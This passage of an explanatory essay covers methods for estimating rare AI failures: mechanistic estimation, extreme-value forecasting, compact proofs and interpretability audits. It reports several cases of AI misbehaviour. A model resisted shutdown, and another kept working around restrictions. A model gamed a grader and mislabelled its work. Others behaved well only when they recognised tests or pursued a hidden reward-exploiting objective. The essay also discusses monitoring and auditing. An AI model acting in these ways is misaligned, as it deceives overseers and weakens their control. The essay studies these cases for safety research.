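The result for rare events is more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each neuron output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes its average output the probability that its input exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events rarer than about one in 5,700, estimating the probability from that many runs gives a larger error than always guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000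 times rarer.

This is the best evidence so far that working from a network's structure can measure failures too rare to find by sampling. However, the setting is very favourable, because the rare event is one neuron passing a threshold, the weights contain no structure from training, and a formula describes the inputs. No formula describes the pharmacy's customers, and Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only from examples as an open problem.

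ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants that the algorithm ignores can become important, so an estimation method would have to identify them. ARC suspects that an explanation built up during training could do this, but has not yet shown how.

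Even random networks are hard to analyse when they are deep. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd began a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

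Participants have published some of the reasons. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which one participant compiled with a language model's help, reports that the advantage of third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. In *predicting a network without running*, another participant, jamesrahenry, measured sampling overtaking the formulas at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. Neither is a controlled study, and most of the leading entrants have not described their methods.

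One of the most accurate published entries combined knowledge of the network's structure with sampling. It used a quick calculation to sort neurons into those that are almost always off, those that are almost always on, and those that are uncertain, then concentrated its sampling on the uncertain ones. The structural knowledge improved the sampling but didn't replace it.

### Networks with fewer than 500 weights

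*AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, shows that training makes the problem much harder. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and keep a running state.

The smallest has ten weights and reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is just the smaller one. ARC wrote an idealised version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1:

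1. After reading x₀, the state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). The first value minus the second is always x₀.
2. After reading x₁, the state becomes (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)).
3. The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. The higher score wins.

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0) and the scores are 2 and −2. The network correctly picks the first position.

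The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. It compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers whose values depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four of the regions, the network is always right even though a₀ and a₁ differ. In the other two, it would always be right only if they were exactly equal, and training has matched them only to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gets some pairs of nearly equal numbers wrong. These pairs make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

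Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The analysis took a few calculations, and it also shows which inputs cause the errors, why, and how to change the weights to remove them. Safety researchers would like to know the same things about dangerous failures in language models.

The method doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. For a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC could explain only part of the next network it studied at length, which has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

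Two of the network's 16 neurons track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous number, and the other holds how far the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons use these values to work out what the maximum would be if one recent number were left out. This helps with the task because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on the same principle, and it was right 99% of the time.

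But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC couldn't match to anything in its design. ARC also couldn't account for the errors in its approximations, which grew as the neurons became more complicated. So it had a plausible account of how the network often finds the right answer but no calculation that gives 95.3%. ARC wrote that it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate the accuracy of most of the larger networks in the collection as efficiently as sampling does.

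Interpretability researchers have explained behaviours in networks far larger than this, but by a different standard. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, for example, explains why the network gets sums right. ARC also wants to calculate how often a network goes wrong, so it can't ignore whatever such an account leaves out. An explanation that covers 95% of a network's behaviour may miss every rare failure, because those failures may depend on details that hardly affect ordinary cases.

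In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, splits the programme into two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. These are one person's judgements, but he has strong reasons to be hopeful about the programme, so his low odds are more informative than high ones would have been.

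### Rare outputs of language models

Before working on random networks, ARC tried a similar idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published the experiments in 2024, and Hilton describes them in *Low probability estimation*. For each model, the researchers generated random text and chose words that the model very rarely ranked as the most likely next word. These words stood in for catastrophes. The researchers used a billion runs to establish each word's probability, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate that probability with only about as much computing as 100,000 runs.

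The best method based on the network's internals split the network's final activations into two parts. Suppose A₁ and B₁ are the parts from one text and A₂ and B₂ are those from another. Combining A₁ with B₂, and A₂ with B₁, gives two more sets of activations without running the network again. With 100,000 texts there are ten billion combinations, and a sorting trick can count the ones that produce the chosen word without checking each one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, as in ARC's example of the three conditions.

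The method that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, in which the researchers favoured words that seemed likely to trigger the chosen output and then corrected for the bias. This was the only one of these comparisons that involved trained language models. It was a limited test of mechanistic understanding, though, because the losing method used only the last layer and no one had worked out how the networks computed anything. The researchers also chose the words for importance sampling using gradients, which are calculated from the weights, so the line between the two kinds of method is somewhat arbitrary, as Hilton acknowledges.

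### Forecasting from the worst cases

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a statistical alternative in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that doesn't require an explanation of the network. Because language models choose words at random, each prompt has some probability of producing a given harmful answer, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, even if the result is one in a billion. A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore still show how likely one was.

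Jones and colleagues look at the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to predict how high they will go in a much larger sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each probability p into a score,

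ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit the line to the top scores in the test and extend it to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

This means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has −ln p = 20, a probability of about two in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 14, or about eight in 10 million. The factor is then 0.7. For a million prompts, the forecast is 14 × 0.7³ = 4.8, a probability of about 0.8%. The developer would have good reason to worry about releasing the network even though it had never given the harmful answer in a test.

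The researchers tried the method on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. It could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and most forecasts for the worst query were within about a factor of ten of the true value. These estimates are coarse but useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures.

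The forecast depends on the tail keeping its shape beyond the range of the test. This is plausible when one mechanism produces both the mild and the severe cases, for example when a harmful answer becomes more likely as questions become more suggestive. The forecast can fail when the worst cases have a separate cause. If the pharmacy's network gives a fatal dose only when a question contains a particular product code, questions without that code may show no sign of the problem. The test prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the real ones.

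Knowing the mechanism could help forecast rare failures even if it doesn't produce a separate estimate. If researchers found that the same circuit caused the mild and severe cases they had seen, they would have more reason to extrapolate from them. If they found a second circuit that ordinary questions never activate, they would know that the forecast was incomplete.

### Proofs

A proof could also cover the product code, because it has to account for every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy. They trained small transformers with a single attention head to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof has to cover 64⁴ possible lists, or about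 17 million.

The network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof doesn't have to go through every list. To show that the largest number always gets enough attention, the proof has to check only the least favourable smaller numbers for each possible maximum. In some proofs of this kind, the work grows as the cube of the number of possible values, and with 64 values that cube is only 262,144. But the smaller numbers that are least favourable for one step of the calculation may not be the least favourable for the next. A proof that uses the worst case for each step separately is shorter and guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

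Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving a guarantee about a network's accuracy, using 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to guarantees closer to the true accuracy. This is one measurable way in which understanding is useful.

The main obstacle was that small errors added up. When the researchers replaced part of the network with a simple pattern, the result differed slightly from the original, with no structure they could describe. A proof can't assume that such differences cancel out. If 10,000 of them can each change a score by up to 0.001, they could change it by 10 in total. If their signs are random, the typical change is at most about 0.1, so when the right answer leads by 1, the network is almost certainly correct. The proof still fails because it must allow for the worst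 case. ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this problem by treating unexplained differences as random unless there is a reason not to, but they give up the guarantee that a proof provides.

Later work has extended the proofs to other small networks. In *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the ReLU layer of networks that use the Pizza algorithm. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without treating it as a table of inputs and outputs.

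Another 2024 project, from the research programme MATS, returned to the generalisation of modular addition for which two teams had published conflicting explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* drew on both to give a new explanation and turned it into a proof about the networks' accuracy. The networks' main task was to combine two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The proof ran about three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. The earlier explanations had given no useful guarantee.

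A guarantee of 95% accuracy is far too weak to rule out rare failures, because the network could still be wrong on as many as 720 of the 14,400 pairs in that task. A million random runs with no failures would support an upper limit of three failures in a million, at 95% confidence. Compact proofs give certainty, which sampling can't, but so far they cover only networks small enough to test completely, and the accuracy they guarantee is too low for the pharmacy to accept for fatal doses.

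## Whether either method holds when conditions change, and what each has added to safety decisions

The pharmacy's upper limit of three failures in a million applies only to questions like the ones it sampled, and next year's customers may ask about other things.

Simulation can cope with some changes. If the pharmacy knows the failure rate pₖ for each kind of question and the share wₖ of questions of that kind, the overall rate is

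p = Σ wₖpₖ,

and it can put in new shares without running the network again. Suppose the network omits a warning in 2% of answers to questions that use brand names and in 0.01% of other answers. If brand names rise from 1% to 10% of questions, the overall rate rises from about 0.03% to about 0.21%. But the pharmacy can do this only for kinds of question it has already sampled, and only if the network behaves the same way in tests as in use. Researchers who study mechanisms hope to predict what a network will do with kinds of input that nobody has tried.

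### Forecasting behaviour from attention patterns

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on 270 small transformers trained to tell valid strings of brackets from invalid ones. The networks could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network using either rule could classify all of them correctly.

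All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. Some networks applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule, while a small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. Two strings are enough to tell the three rules apart:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
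|---|---|---|---|
|)( | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| ))(( | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The networks in the small group did not use the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, where it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a circuit that formed early in training, and that later training suppressed the circuit only for familiar strings. If so, someone could have tested the networks on familiar strings indefinitely without finding the rule.

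To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at its attention at the end of familiar strings, where it outputs its classification. In some attention heads, the amount of attention distinguished positions that break the nesting rule from all others. A position breaks the rule when closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as only the third does in "())(". Networks with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, both among two-layer networks and among three-layer ones.

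A second experiment used 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two possible rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The rules differ on a sentence such as "The dogs that can wait will bark", where moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dogs that can wait bark?", and moving the first gives "Can the dogs that wait will bark?" Networks with attention heads that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences tended to apply the correct rule to new ones.

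The attention patterns were useful for forecasting even when they were not part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly and measured the effect on the new strings. Networks whose heads always attended to the positions that break the nesting rule became worse at applying it. Networks whose heads switched between positions depending on how the string ended became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their patterns helped to predict whether a network would apply it. In the question task, removing the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

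These results also cast doubt on a common way of testing mechanisms. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and that drop was only weakly correlated with the effect on new strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Some heads also changed what they attended to when the strings changed. But the evidence on causes is mixed, because Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which features that affected a network's output on familiar data predicted its errors on new data better than other features did.

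The forecasts depended on having hundreds of similar networks with known behaviour, which the researchers used to learn which patterns go with which rule. A developer usually has one network to assess. Li and colleagues also knew the candidate rules in advance and could write strings to distinguish them. Anyone who can do that can run the network on those strings and see directly which rule it follows. Forecasting from a network's internals would be most valuable when nobody knows what test to write, which is a harder problem than the one Li and colleagues solved. They also expect forecasting to be more difficult in large networks, where individual heads have less distinct roles.

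*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a good interpretation should help anticipate failures that existing tests miss. In one of its examples, a machine translation network's choice of gendered words might depend on a person's profession or on a direct representation of gender. Researchers might reproduce the evidence for both explanations, so they would have to compare the explanations' predictions on new data before deciding which to act on.

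### A network that worked for longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports a case in which the company's pre-release tests had not covered the conditions of use. The network involved was trained to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the tests had not revealed. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for another way to finish the task, whereas earlier networks tended to stop and return to the user.

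A longer task gives a network more chances to do something wrong. If a network takes an unwanted action with probability q at each step, independently of other steps, its probability of doing so at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in 10,000, that is about 0.1% for a task of ten steps and 63% for a task of 10,000 steps. A developer could forecast this increase from short tests if q stayed the same. OpenAI's account suggests that q changed, because the network persisted where earlier ones gave up. Some of the problems were also sequences of actions that each looked acceptable alone, so testing single actions would have missed them.

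OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the network to retain its instructions for longer, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, and gave users more ways to inspect and control the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the network had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious new cases.

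The pre-release tests failed because they did not resemble the new kind of use, and OpenAI found the problem by watching real use on a small scale. Both the tests and the correction relied on running the network, and none of the changes OpenAI lists relied on an explanation of what happened inside it. Nobody knows whether such an explanation would have given an earlier warning. If researchers had derived it from short tasks, it could have failed for the same reason as the tests, much as deletions on familiar strings would have misled Li and colleagues.

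OpenAI notes that replaying an incident may not reproduce the original action, because of randomness and because the surroundings can't be rebuilt perfectly. Tests made from past incidents are also likely to be best at finding similar failures. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that developers should begin with limited use under close monitoring. That advice seems right for failures a developer can stop in time, but less reassuring for a failure that does serious harm the first time it happens.

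### Correcting for evaluation awareness

Simulation also relies on a network behaving the same way in a test as in use. GPT-5.2 seldom identified OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, but other safety tests are easier to recognise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but much of the apparent improvement came from the network recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action.

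Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a network's activations, or subtracting it, to change the network's behaviour. They took the list from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In simplified form, if h₁ is the activation on a prompt about being tested and h₀ is the activation on a matching prompt without that content, then

v = h₁ − h₀,

and the researchers replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength. With this change in place, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases.

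The direction v might carry something related to good conduct as well as evaluation awareness, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that the unaltered network would never show. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. The 8% shows that the 0% was not good evidence of safety, but it does not predict the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because the tests were contrived and customers did not receive the altered network.

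This is a clear example of internal analysis changing how people should read a safety test. The analysis required very little understanding of the network, because it used a single direction, v, to represent everything the network computes about being tested. That direction is a crude minimal model, and it was useful only in combination with running the network, since v doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour and the tests alone gave a misleading 0%.

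### Putting activations into words

Steering requires researchers to know in advance what they want to change. Anthropic has since developed a tool that produces written descriptions of a network's activations, which auditors can read for problems they had not thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the network under study:

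1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description z.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

As Anthropic explains, researchers can't check directly whether a description is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They report the result as

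1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require z to be readable or true. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of the text preceding each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Without the first step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

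The tool has led to findings that other evidence supported. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the network used it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a type of code that its instructions prohibited and labelled its work as not containing that code. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the network's written output never did.

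However, when the researchers checked the descriptions' statements about the text the network had been reading, a substantial share were wrong, and that share did not fall with training. For example, a description might name a particular book when the text only concerned the same period of history. Statements about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm them by other means. They can compare statements about the text with the text itself, but they have no such check for statements about what the network intends.

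In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem lies in the score itself, because a description can identify an activation without saying anything true about what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the network suspects a trick question" whenever a pharmacy customer uses a brand name. The reconstructor could learn to associate that phrase with the brand-name activation and recover it exactly, so a false explanation would get a perfect score.

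Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, for example by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the network. Its rhyme changed as intended about half the time. To study evaluation awareness, they made tests more realistic or steered the network towards or away from the subject of tests, and mentions of testing in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a connection between the activations and behaviour, but deny that they establish a belief about being tested, since an activation that tracked artificial wording or the layout of an exam question would respond in the same way. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting what the network will do when a real situation happens to look artificial, though it may not matter much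 to an auditor who wants to know whether tests are realistic.

The measurements are also hard to interpret as rates. The researchers took 50 points from each transcript and flagged the whole transcript if any one description mentioned a test. Even if only one in 1,000 descriptions were a false alarm, they would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, assuming the errors were independent. They flagged two of 50 transcripts from real programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests. On ten of 16 test suites they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the network never wrote about being tested. But on a blackmail scenario, where the network did write about it, the tool found less awareness than a reader of the transcripts would have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one condition with another.

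Better reconstruction does not always make the tool more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained versions for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and tested them on tasks that resemble audits. Every score improved early in training, but some, including one for identifying the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem, later declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions gradually lose information that helps an auditor but does little for reconstruction. Rewarding true statements made the descriptions more accurate when done in a short final phase, but vague when done throughout training.

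Their most encouraging result concerns information the network uses but does not report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period, either from the writer's text or from descriptions of its own activations on that text. It nearly always did better with the descriptions. The advantage may be smaller for stronger networks, since Claude Opus 4.8 made the same judgments from the text much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did.

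Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and others that several techniques based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a network's behaviour. Under Woodward's test, someone who understands a behaviour should be able to make such predictions. A natural language autoencoder is therefore best treated as a source of suggestions. It is itself a large network that nobody can follow step by step, so researchers who use it to explain another network also need evidence that its explanations are accurate.

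### Auditing a network with a hidden objective

An auditing method is easier to judge when someone already knows the right answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a network to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases without admitting why.

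Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the network. Three had its weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only send the network messages and did not find it. This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much studying the network's internals helped, because the successful teams could also search the documents that had taught it the objective. Nanda's team, who admire the study, point out that some of the solutions were essentially an elaborate search for suspicious documents, and they doubt that this would work on a network whose objective arose by accident.

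Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the exercise with an automated auditor, a language model that could talk to the network and use various tools. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could identify the hidden objective without any training data. Sparse autoencoders, trained on general text, did not reliably help. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the network to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

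That result makes a stronger case for looking inside the network, since there were no incriminating documents to search. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited network, so it already contained some information about the fictional study. The findings also depended on which layer the researchers examined. A tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor using it could have noticed the chocolate without learning the reason for it. When auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did very well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help further.

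The auditors with autoencoders did not find significantly more of the network's odd behaviors either. In this experiment, auditors saw what the network did by running it, and the autoencoders mainly helped them connect a behavior they had already seen to its cause.

### Evidence for a safety case

A developer eventually has to combine evidence like this to make a decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Because the argument is specific to that context, a safety case for the pharmacy's advice network would need revising before the network was allowed to order medicines.

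In such an argument, simulation and internal analysis would support different steps. A replay of customers' questions can support a claim about how often warnings go missing. Evidence from inside the network can show whether it recognised the replay as a test, and so whether that rate is reliable. Recent audits of Anthropic's networks have mainly used internal analysis for this kind of checking. Besides the findings on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used autoencoders during the training of Opus 4.8 to find cases where the network seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Findings like these can give a developer reason to distrust a test or repair the training data, but they do not make a positive case that a network is safe.

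Developers increasingly need such arguments before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The work had become more urgent after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming network, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. Simulation has less to draw on during training, because the network has no customers yet and past conversations come from less capable networks. The network's activations, however, are as available during training as they are after release.

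### The dispute over what counts as progress

Researchers who study the inside of networks disagree about whether to aim to understand them fully. Nanda's team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks by working out the complete algorithm from the weights. By December 2025 the team had largely given up that aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

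The team gave several reasons for the change. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks compensated for removed components, which made experiments hard to interpret. Modern networks also work through long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, which existing techniques handle badly. The team thinks networks contain some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of untidy rules. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest.

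Nanda's team expected classifiers built from a few readable features to hold up better on new kinds of data than ordinary ones, a reasonable expectation that many people probably still share. The classifiers mostly did not do better, although a study of classifiers for personal information found an advantage except on English text alone.

The team also found that studying behaviour could be enough to explain it, without examining activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown while working through a list of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. To test this, they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and Gemini then always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's programming networks still occasionally resisted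 shutdown with the clearer instructions, so the explanation that worked for Gemini did not cover every network.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks at OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a network from the outside with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with false assumptions that a proper debugger would expose at once. He also argues that advanced systems will probably differ from current ones, and that a developer who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it.

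Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, using replacement and deletion tests like those on the modular addition network. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. He takes this as a sign that the field has demanding targets to work towards, but it also indicates how far away full understanding is.

One commenter on Gao's essay argues that the goal is unattainable, because even a perfect answer to a single question about a network requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn it. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether every small region of inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. This is a realistic worry, since the heads that Li and colleagues studied changed roles depending on the strings. If large networks are like this, a developer would have to know which region a new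 input belonged to before using any explanation of it.

Critics of the pragmatic programme fear that it will reward high task scores at the expense of understanding. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should work this way but thinks too many researchers already do. It also acknowledges that task scores can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a network writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss every careful deception.

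The team's leading example partly supports the critics. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the network towards treating its situation as real use. They had no target score, and the result became a way to correct a safety test only afterwards. But their method was far simpler than the sparse autoencoders the field had spent years on, which did not outperform it.

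The two programmes overlap because a task can test understanding. Nanda's team counts a correct prediction about an untried intervention as a valid task, and Gao wants explanations to pass tests of the same general kind. The programmes differ mainly over how long to continue without a practical result. Gao's case rests on the expectation that deep understanding will carry over to new systems, but his essay gives no example of such understanding revealing a failure that a developer's testing had missed. That expectation is a good reason to continue the research, but until there is such an example, a developer can't cite the expectation as evidence that a particular network is safe.
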